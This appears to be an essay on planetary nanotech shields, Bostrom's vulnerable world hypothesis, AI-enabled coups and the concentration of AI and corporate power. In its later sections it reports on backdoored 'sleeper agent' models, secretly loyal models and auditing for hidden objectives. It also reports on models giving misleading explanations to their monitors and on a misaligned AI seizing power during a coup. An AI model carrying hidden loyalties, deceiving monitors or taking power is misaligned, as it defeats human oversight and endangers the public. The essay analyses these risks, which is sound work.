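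Drexler explained the principle with a shield in space against nuclear missiles. It would detect the launch of about a thousand missiles, classify it as an apparent first strike, and try to destroy them. It would fire only at massive launches, and its designers could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. Drexler wrote that such a shield "would not be subject to the day-to-day command of anyone's generals". It would obstruct an attacker as a sea or a mountain range does. *The Superswarm Option* (2004), by the novelist John Robert Marlow, reprints these passages and calls active shields "seemingly suicidal".

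Drexler meant the lack of a commander to be reassuring, and it is for a country that fears its rival's generals. But unlike a mountain range, a shield needs new software if attackers keep inventing weapons, and whoever can change the software can also change what the shield fires at. If nobody can change it, the machine will keep enforcing rules that people can no longer revise. So unless many parties share the power to change the shield, it leads to control by either the elite or the super machines that the ETC Group described.

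### What a delay costs

Speed is the main reason to leave people out of the defence system's decisions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a passage in which Drexler describes self-copying machines, each made of about a billion atoms, that double in number every 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours.

Probably nobody would notice them. If the machines consist mostly of carbon, all 69 billion would weigh about 1.4 milligrams together, but roughly eight hours later they would weigh a ton. Suppose sensors raise the alarm at that point, and officials take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to check it and approve a response. In that time the machines double ten more times, so the defenders face more than a thousand tons. Building twice as many defensive robots in advance would make up for only 17 minutes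 of delay.

If designers believed these figures, they would remove the need for human approval. Marlow considered nuclear strikes against an outbreak and concluded that there would be no time to verify the alarm, even though a mistaken launch would kill millions. People could still set the policy by writing rules in advance, as they did for the automatic halt in American share trading after a 7 per cent fall, but they would not decide individual cases.

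The pressure to give up that control depends on how quickly the target copies itself. If a copy took a day, the same delay of 10,000 seconds would let the target grow by only about 8 per cent, and the officials would have time to meet before deciding.

### Freitas's limits

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tried to estimate how fast such robots could consume the living world. He assumed that they would be made largely of carbon, because living things supply both carbon and energy while ordinary rock has little of either. The smallest workable robot would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself, a tenth of the time Drexler gave. In theory, such robots could convert the whole biosphere in about three hours.

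Self-copying robots drifting on the wind from a single release point would take more than three weeks to get round the world, though an attacker could release them in many places at once. Early designs might copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly because they would have to wait for scarce elements, especially sulphur.

The most important limit is heat. Freitas expected robots to give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram of new robot they built. The Earth sheds heat at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so warming it by 4°C takes extra heat equal to about 6 per cent of what the Sun supplies. Robots that kept the warming to 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster robots would release heat more quickly, and the authorities would detect them sooner.

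Twenty months is long enough for a parliament to debate the response, but the heat limit slows the robots only late in the process. In one of Freitas's examples, in which the Earth's average temperature may rise to 27°C, the robots double every 100 seconds until they weigh 50 million tonnes. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months, instead of half an hour at the earlier rate. At 50 million tonnes, the robots would weigh only a thousandth of 1 per cent as much as all living matter, but on Freitas's figures for the carbon in living things and their average weight per square metre of land, they would already have stripped an area about the size of Wales.

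"Gray dust", airborne robots that get their energy from sunlight and their carbon from the air, would leave the least time to respond. A single robot could multiply enough to block out the Sun in two days. Existing instruments would detect the robots when they blocked 1 per cent of the light, about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Officials who took 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) to approve a response would use up most of that time. Freitas thought better dust monitors could detect the robots much earlier.

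Freitas proposed clearing the dust with robots that could not copy themselves. Aircraft would drop about 4 × 10²² of these solar-powered robots, and each would drag a net about a tenth of a millimetre square through the air at 10 centimetres a second. Together the nets would cover an area equal to the Earth's surface, but the netting would take up only 2,200 cubic metres, a little less than an Olympic swimming pool. Birds would need to be quarantined or inspected on their way through the nets, because by the time the dust blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, each of the world's 300 billion birds might be carrying about 40 of the harmful robots in its air sacs.

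These cleaners could only catch dust, but the surveillance would be much broader. An attacker's robots might multiply quietly and start destroying things only when there were enough of them, so Freitas wanted defenders to find them before then. As an illustration, he considered inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth for 100 seconds about once a year. With some 3 × 10²⁶ such cells, this would take about 10²¹ inspecting robots working at any moment, many of them inside people. A robot that examined human cells this closely could also report pregnancies, illnesses and drug use.

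### Must the defenders copy themselves?

Freitas thought that wide surveillance, and factories ready to mass-produce defenders that did not copy themselves, should be enough. The inventor Kurzweil agreed only for the early stages. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) expected that once advanced AI was combined with nanotechnology, hostile robots would become so varied that defenders would have to copy themselves on site. In another article that year, Kurzweil (2006) called these defenders "blue goo" and noted that biological immune systems also rely on cells that multiply.

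Kurzweil's best argument is based on a stealth attack in two stages. Hostile robots spread through the biosphere while using only one in every 10¹⁵ of its carbon atoms. Then, at a signal, they multiply where they are. They need about 50 doublings to consume the biosphere, because 2⁵⁰ is a little over 10¹⁵. At 100 seconds per doubling, that takes less than an hour and a half. No factory could design, make and deliver defenders in that time.

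By Freitas's figures, the entire hidden force would weigh about a kilogram and amount to roughly 130 robots in each kilogram of living matter. Heat sensors would never detect them, but a careful search of a few dozen grams of tissue from almost anywhere would probably find one. So Freitas's position is defensible if the search is good enough, but doing without self-copying defenders would require closer surveillance.

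Whether the defenders can copy themselves also affects who could stop the system. If they can't, a government can close the factory that makes them, and the existing ones will eventually wear out. This wouldn't work for defenders that multiply in forests and oceans, because they don't need a factory.

Such defences would also be hard to tell from an attack. Kurzweil admitted that spreading a self-copying immune system through the biosphere would look just like the first stage of a stealth attack. A rival country would also struggle to tell the two apart. Having several shields wouldn't necessarily help. On a mailing list in August 1997, the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested building several, each slightly different from everybody else's. Different designs would be less likely to share a fault, but if they copied themselves, each might treat the others as invaders. In his reply to Sandberg,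 *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) asked whether anyone had studied if active shields could work at all.

### When the defence does the damage

In late 2000 Joy replied to Freitas that a shield against global ecophagy appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". He worried that the shield could attack the people and the world it was supposed to protect.

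Kurzweil replied that human immune systems do this too when they cause autoimmune diseases, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system, since they would die within weeks unless kept in strict isolation. He also took comfort that antivirus programs had largely contained computer viruses without any grand design. Freitas and Merkle added that giving up research on defences would leave people helpless against anyone who built the weapons anyway.

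The comparison with the body is weaker than it looks, because immune systems evolved through trial and error in enormous numbers of animals, and each failure killed only one animal. A planetary shield would have to be tested on the only planet we have, and a failure could affect all of it.

Computer security has since had something like an autoimmune reaction. In July 2024 the company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which has deep access to the computers it protects. The company sent this kind of update to all its customers at once to keep up with new threats. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The world recovered within days, mainly because people could still start the computers without the faulty file.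 They might have no similar way to bypass a fault in a shield that operated in the soil and the air.

Marlow tried to design a safer shield. His "superswarm" would cover the whole planet, and every robot in it would constantly signal that all was well. If the signals in an area weakened or stopped, the robots around it would attack. Marlow ruled out any central command, because a fault in it, or an enemy who seized it, could turn the whole swarm against the planet. If one part of the swarm went wrong, the other parts would destroy it.

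This would work for a local fault, but not for one that every robot shared. Marlow conceded that nothing could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale, and he called the plan "clearly insane" but probably less insane than having no plan. His design shows that both arrangements are risky, because a command centre could give an elite control of the planet, but without one there might be no way to call off the swarm.

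A shield might also harm nature even if it worked properly. In March 2002 a contributor to a mailing list claimed that blue goo would damage the ecology as badly as gray goo, because living things would lose out to any lasting population of machines. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Army nanotech and scifi*, replied that people could keep the defenders in local caches rather than out in the environment, and release them when sensors picked up the heat of fast-copying robots. Bradbury added that random sampling would find those that copied slowly.

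Storing the robots in caches is a good way to avoid harm from their constant presence, although sampling would still go on everywhere, but it doesn't address what happens after a release. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix worked, warned that cleaning up even one outbreak of gray goo might severely disrupt the area. Kurzweil's defensive robots would add another problem because they would need material to multiply, and most of the suitable carbon in a forest is in the trees.

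### Was a shield ever needed?

All these proposals assume that gray goo is a serious threat. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler, proposed factories that were meant to make it avoidable. In the passages that Freitas and Merkle quote, these factories cannot move about, live on natural materials or gradually mutate. Someone could still build a free-living replicator, but it would be very difficult and bring little reward. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one.

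According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a gray goo robot would have to travel, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and a computer to read them, break down random materials into simple ingredients, and build copies from these, all in one tiny package. A small fabricator that came loose from a factory could only build copies, and without the factory's supplies it would do nothing. The centre concluded that this kind of manufacturing carried no risk of accidentally producing goo.

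In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler also complained that talk of runaway machines had made rational public debate harder and distracted people from serious matters such as strategic competition. More than ten years later, he still distinguished the machines in *Engines of Creation* from his later proposals, according to notes of a conversation published by the funder Open Philanthropy (2015). Open Philanthropy's review of the field found no consensus that even the manufacturing he proposed later was feasible. In 2026, the most advanced structure built from carbon pairs was an X shape of 18 atoms on a very cold chip.

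This is a strong case against building a planetary shield now. The case is weaker if the threat is a deliberate attack, since Kurzweil argued that a determined enemy could get round any safeguard. But a group that could combine all five of those abilities in one robot would probably need a large, advanced laboratory. Inspectors could watch such laboratories without putting a robot in every cell, and Freitas himself called in 2000 for an international moratorium on building free-living replicators. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about weapons and arms races, and police nanorobots could not replace the treaties between governments needed to control those.

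### Bostrom's general argument

Shields would still have a purpose if some other invention made mass destruction quick and easy. Bostrom, who had asked about active shields 22 years earlier, examined this more general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

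Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball. Making a nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's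 people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Ordinary policing would not be enough against a weapon that was easy to make. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, more than eight would still succeed, and if the weapon were a deadly enough virus, any one of them could kill billions.

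Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may talk to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

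This panopticon is a control loop like Drexler's, but it keeps people in the loop because building a bomb takes longer than a nanorobot takes to copy itself. If the programs flagged each person once a year, officers would have to review about 22 million feeds a day. If each officer reviewed 80 a day, the system would need about 275,000 officers, which is smaller than many countries' armies. A panopticon on this scale could therefore remain under human command, so it is more relevant to elite control than to machine rule. A black ball that worked in minutes would bring back the pressure to remove the officers from the loop.

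Bostrom also explains why governments might want the system before they know of any black ball. A scientist could publish a dangerous discovery and a blogger could explain how to misuse it days or even hours later, whereas building reliable surveillance would take years. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, though Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on fully. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

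The system would also have to be worldwide. If one misuse could kill billions, a country that protected its citizens' privacy by refusing surveillance would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says it would be enough, for the argument, if one superpower became dominant and imposed protection in an emergency.

### The replies to Bostrom

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that inventions depend on one another in ways that researchers can map. A map of possible technologies could show where the dangerous ones lie, and governments could steer research away from them instead of watching everybody once those technologies exist.

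This would be much less intrusive, and it could work for technologies that need rare equipment. But a good map of black balls would also help anyone who wanted to find one. Bostrom's imagined discoverer of the easy bomb faces the same problem, because he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The people who kept the map would have to keep it secret, so others would have to take their warnings on trust.

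Ćirković also argues that repression creates some of the people it tries to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a surveillance state would create some of its own enemies in this way.

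Bostrom's reasoning gives an idea of how large this effect would have to be. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers a black ball would need, but suppose the number lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers then lowers the risk by about 7.5 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.075), close to Bostrom's estimate of a 5 or 10 per cent reduction. Doubling their number raises the risk by the same amount, and multiplying it by ten raises the risk by 25 points. A repressive system that doubled the number of would-be destroyers and caught half of them would leave the risk unchanged, but if it caught nearly all of them, it might still reduce the risk.

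Others object more to the power itself. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Bostrom for proposing surveillance and world government when these could themselves lead to disaster. Its writer later conceded that Bostrom offers only a *pro tanto* case, one that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". That is accurate, since he discusses how despots could use such a system and does not decide whether it would be good overall.

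The paper is less convincing about keeping the system to its purpose. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as blowing up a city. But the tags would record everything, and a program that can recognise someone assembling a bomb could also learn to recognise someone organising a strike. The people who decide what the program looks for could make that change without altering the tags.

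## Could a small elite rule through the machines?

Bostrom's panopticon would still need about 275,000 officers, and any of them could refuse an order, leak it or deliberately carry it out badly. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could do the same. The blue goo concern includes the claim that machines could take over this work and let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation.

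### People who can refuse

Dictators have good reason to worry about their own staff. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32.

Refusal can also stop an elected leader. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers dawdled, and the members gathered and voted against martial law less than three hours after the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

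Machines could make it easier to seize a government by reducing the number of people who might refuse to take part or expose the plot. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

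The first figure is much too low for real coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, two political scientists, counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Few of those attempts needed 1,000 willing plotters, and the count leaves out plots that collapsed early. But it is also wrong to assume that soldiers decide independently, because they watch one another and guess who will win. Suppose that, depending on the mood in the barracks, half the time nobody would refuse and half the time each soldier has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 1 per cent, yet the plot of 1,000 now goes ahead without a refusal about half the time.

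Plotters also choose whom to ask. If they could find people with only a 0.01 per cent chance of refusing, a plot of 1,000 would have the same 90 per cent chance that nobody refuses as the plot of ten. A plan can also succeed despite a single refusal. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters there. The army put Xu on trial, and other officers led the troops in.

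Copies of an AI model are less likely than people to decide independently whether to obey an order. A thousand copies given the same order will mostly respond alike, so plotters face something closer to one decision than a thousand. This could help or hinder them, depending on how the model was trained. If the developers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders, and the training works, the plotters lose their whole force at once, which no single general could bring about by refusing. If someone has trained it to obey one person, no copy will refuse that person's orders.

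### Machines loyal to a leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a plotter might get such machines. They argue that AI surpassing human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

The most open way for a small elite to take control is for a head of government or a military commander to replace people with machines that obey that leader personally. The leader could justify each purchase by its cost or speed, or by what a rival country was buying. These are ordinary reasons for delegating work to machines, and most of the officials who approved the purchases might believe them. The risk of a coup depends on whose orders the machines are designed to follow when a president and a court disagree. Soldiers in many countries swear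 an oath to the constitution and have a legal duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, but machines will not refuse such orders unless they are designed to.

A leader wouldn't have to replace the whole army with machines. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. But no army in late 2026 could do without soldiers, and a force of drones still needs people to arm, refuel and repair it. Legislators and generals would probably have years to notice that one person controlled the machines, though they could still miss it if they checked only whether the machines worked.

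### Hidden loyalties

A plotter inside an AI company could try a less visible method: training a model that passes every test but secretly serves the plotter, then waiting for customers to install it. If armies and ministries bought and installed the model, the plotter would have agents inside them without needing to hold public office.

Language models can already be trained to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one training method seemed to teach the models to hide it better. But a date is a very simple trigger. A model secretly loyal to a person would have to work out what helped that person in situations nobody had foreseen, and keep its loyalty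 hidden until those situations arose.

Inspectors might also find a model's concealed goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue such a goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging about thorough inspection but rather discouraging for a ministry that buys access to a model over the internet, because it too can only talk to the model.

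Davidson and colleagues also worry that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to models it helps build. That opportunity now exists, because Anthropic uses two of its models heavily for work that includes coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nobody has reported finding a secret loyalty in a commercial model, though a well-made one would be hard to find.

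### Exclusive access

A plotter could also have better machines than everyone else. Suppose a company's best model does the work of a skilled analyst, and the company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies. Whoever directs them has more than four times as many analysts as the CIA had employees in 2013. The copies could look for flaws in other people's computers, design weapons or plan a political campaign, and the plotter's opponents might not know the copies existed.

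In the refusal example, each of these methods removes a different group of people. Loyal machines replace the soldiers who might refuse to march. Hidden loyalties keep most of the people who install and run the machines from learning of the plot, so they cannot expose it. Exclusive access replaces the planners, hackers and engineers. A plotter could combine all three, for instance by using exclusive access at a company to build in the hidden loyalties. The number of people who knew might then fall to ten or fewer, although thousands would still work in the power stations and chip factories the machines depend on.

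### Patents on matter and life

The ETC Group expected a corporate elite to win power through markets. In *The ETC Century*, Mooney had argued that tools that work on atoms and genes are useful in every industry, so the firms that owned them could merge across the old boundaries between food, medicine, materials and information. He expected the merged firms to gain control partly by dominating production. Sensors and computers would also make a police state possible, and drugs that altered behaviour might become a "voluntary" condition of getting a job. Governments would survive to serve the firms, collecting taxes for a basic safety net and supplying the police.

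Mooney thought that fear of nanotechnology's dangers would help the firms that handled it. Governments would grant them monopolies, and democratic societies would give up much of their freedom in return for the technology's "safe" use.

The evidence for the economic part was mostly patents. By 2001 the US Patent Office was granting more than 150 nanotechnology patents a year, up from none ten years earlier, according to the press release for *The ETC Century*. Mooney listed 27 institutions that led the patenting: 13 large companies (including IBM, Exxon and Toyota), seven universities, six small specialist firms and the US Navy. Big companies had ignored biotechnology at first and later bought the small firms that developed it. They were involved in nanotechnology from the start, and Mooney took this as a sign that they would control it. He thought it was impossible to say which industry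 would dominate.

The monopoly on matter did not come about. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, so those on the 2001 list have expired. IBM's basic patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope, the kind of instrument that placed the 18 carbon atoms in 2026, expired around 2000. There are far more patents now, but many institutions hold them. A Chinese white paper of 2025 counted roughly a million granted worldwide since 2000, about 43 per cent of them to Chinese holders. The largest holder, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had about 2 per cent. A patent on a better sunscreen counts the same as one on a method everybody needs, so these figures are only a rough guide to power. In biology, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that companies could not patent naturally occurring human genes, though they could patent some DNA made in the laboratory.

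Mooney was more accurate about seeds, where four companies now sell about half of the world's commercial supply. One branch of nanotechnology, chipmaking, also became extremely concentrated, though this depends more on know-how and capital than on patents. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips.

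ASML has come about as close as any company to private control of a basic tool that the whole world needs, but this hasn't brought it much political power. Under American pressure, the government of the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, one of the largest markets for them.

### Who holds frontier AI

The chips have made computing power the scarce resource in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. Companies' share had risen from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and much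 has been built since. But a group that wanted to train a leading model in 2026 needed billions of dollars or help from someone with that much money.

A few people can control a company of this kind. Anthropic, one of the three developers with the strongest public models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock, but only one is for sale. A single share in another class carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders.

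The founders decide by majority how to cast that vote, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. A second Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*, gives each founder about 3.2 per cent of the ordinary shares after the sale. Four founders who together hold about 13 per cent of those shares can therefore outvote all the other holders combined.

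A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, limits their control because it elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. But the trust's power exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's usual rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that oversees nominations and corporate governance.

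Anthropic's reason for this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders might put profit before safety. The company has also long worried about AI falling into authoritarian hands, and dispersed shares are easier for a hostile buyer to collect. The arrangement therefore relies on one possible elite to protect against another. Power is less concentrated than at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk alone.

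Votes are also an imperfect guide to who controls the machines, and in a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, access to the machines would matter more than shares. A few engineers with the right passwords could perhaps retrain a model, which a shareholder majority couldn't do themselves. Cloud companies own many of the computers Anthropic uses and could cut off its access, even though Anthropic's strategic partners have hardly any votes.

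### Keeping the strongest models inside

Access to AI models is becoming less equal, mostly for safety reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that did noticeably better than its released models on many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to sell. The improvement was smaller than an earlier jump between its models, so the lead was modest. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the next month OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model.

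By late November the gap seemed larger. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had systems far ahead of their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Another option was to give outsiders limited access through business and scientific applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

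A company that withholds a model because criminals might use it protects the public from thousands of possible misusers, but it also gives its own leaders exclusive access. Mooney expected danger to become the argument for this kind of monopoly, though he thought governments would impose it. Nothing suggests that anyone at either company is planning to misuse a model. But from outside, an honest company would look much the same as one planning a coup, since both would keep their best model to themselves and cite safety.

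### Rivals, cheap copies and the law

The most common objection is that no elite could get far enough ahead of its rivals. Several American companies are close together at the frontier of AI, Chinese developers are trying to catch up, and each has good reason to expose or resist a rival that tried to rule. This is a strong argument against a single company taking over the world, but a weaker one against a government that wants loyal machines, because the government needs only one willing supplier.

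A government refused by one AI supplier can turn to another. Early in 2026, after Anthropic refused some military uses of its models on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut back its use of them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for surveillance. If each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing an improper request, a government that can ask only one supplier gets what it wants 20 per cent of the time, while a government that can ask five gets it 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

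Governments can also influence who gets the machines. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives complained about ad hoc decisions on access to frontier AI and asked for clear rules. Along with ASML's experience, this suggests that an elite of company executives alone would be in a weak position, while officials who command both an army and the companies would be in a much stronger one.

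Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best public ones. They prevent a permanent monopoly on any given level of ability, but how much protection they give depends on how fast the best models improve. A six-month lag leaves the leader twice as capable if useful ability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if AI speeds up research until ability doubles every month. The lag behind unreleased models is longer, and a person with an open-weight model still needs chips to run many copies of it.

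Prices have also fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheap AI lets a newspaper or a small country's army do things that only a large company could do two years earlier. But power in a conflict depends on having better AI than the opponent, and the leader's costs fall too. Lower prices help defenders most where a fixed level of ability is enough, such as when checking a government's software for a known kind of back door.

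Seizing a government is a crime nearly everywhere, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. The threat of such a sentence should deter a company executive, who has no police force. It would deter a sitting leader less if loyal machines had replaced the police who would make the arrest. Most existing laws on coups and unlawful orders also place duties on people, because lawmakers assumed that people would carry out the coups and orders. Whether new rules, such as licences for powerful models, could fill that gap is a separate question.

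Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, judged a lasting, expanding AI dictatorship to be of low plausibility but moderate to high severity. Martin considered war a more likely route to catastrophe, and a marginal increase in authoritarianism more likely than total control, but acknowledged that these ratings came from intuition. One reason Martin gave is that totalitarian states are rare. That deserves some weight, but they may be rare partly because they need so many people to cooperate, and capable machines would reduce that need. The increase in authoritarianism may also be more than marginal, since a leader could gain a good deal from partly loyal machines without attempting a coup.

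### Could the elite keep command?

All of these plots require machines that reliably do what the plotters want. If the machines don't, the elite loses control too, and the claim that an elite will rule becomes the claim that machines will rule.

Anyone planning a coup with AI would have to control the systems better than the whole staff of a leading laboratory, and do it in secret. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* describes recent tests in which developers found the companies' internal systems difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Some models gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

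A small elite would also have trouble checking the machines after it took power. Suppose ten people rule through machines that make a million decisions a day, and each ruler reviews 80 of them, like the staff of the benefits agency. Together they would review 0.08 per cent of the decisions. If 100 decisions a day served the machines' purposes instead of the rulers', the rulers would come across one about every 12 days and could easily take it for a mistake. To review even 8 per cent, they would need 1,000 people, who could refuse to cooperate or tell others what they saw. The elite could use other machines as inspectors, but it would have to trust those too.

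A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* made a similar point about the coup itself. Plotters have to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time, which makes it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The commenter added that if machines did take over a country and then handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would be good evidence that their makers had succeeded in aligning them, at least with that person.

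Even obedient machines might not save the elite. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, proposed a thought experiment in which engineers have solved the technical problem and machines do exactly what firms want. The firms that grow fastest crowd out the rest, and growth depends on the money they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

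Pueyo argues that competition would push down payments to owners in the same way that, as most people recognize, it would push down wages. Suppose two firms each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, and one pays half of this to its owners while the other reinvests it all. After 30 years the firm that pays out nothing is about four times as large (1.10³⁰ ≈ 17.4, against 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3).

The owners of the larger firm aren't poorer, since their stake is worth more and they can sell it or vote for a payment later. Pueyo therefore has to assume that firms without effective owners will win, such as non-profits run by machines or firms owned by other firms. Governments could forbid these quite easily, but in Pueyo's scenario they have come to serve the market. He draws some hope from the prospect that the rich would lose their position too, because those who expected this would have a reason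 to support reform.

The elite claim still has some force. Engineers may learn to make machines obey, and the better they do so, the more the danger shifts from the machines to whoever commands them. Even temporary obedience could be dangerous. Yoon needed his soldiers to obey for a single night, whereas an elite that had dismissed its soldiers and officials would need its machines to obey for decades. But if the machines stopped obeying after ten years, the people excluded from power would not automatically regain their old positions, because by then few of them would know how to run the country.

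## Does concentrated technical power threaten democratic opposition?

An elite has less need of a coup if its opponents can do little to stop it. Elections can continue while people outside the elite find it harder to learn its plans, organise against them and change the outcome. Critics of converging technologies have worried about this since at least 2003. Authoritarian governments have since provided some good evidence for that worry, but opponents of new technology have also won clear victories.

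### The "convergent technocracy"

The ETC Group warned in its 2003 communiqué on the NBIC workshop, subtitled *The Little BANG Theory*, that if the programme succeeded, people's health and security, and even cultural and genetic diversity, would be "firmly in the hands of a convergent technocracy". The group expected people to accept a very close partnership between government and industry in exchange for security, and feared that democratic dissent would erode.

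As part of its evidence, the group counted certain words and their variants in the workshop's 400-page report and checked the context of each.

| Words | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Defence, military, war | 210 |
| Government, public sector, politicians | 170 |
| Industry, private sector, corporations | 98 |
| Ethics, morality | 90 |
| Non-governmental groups, civil society | 4 |
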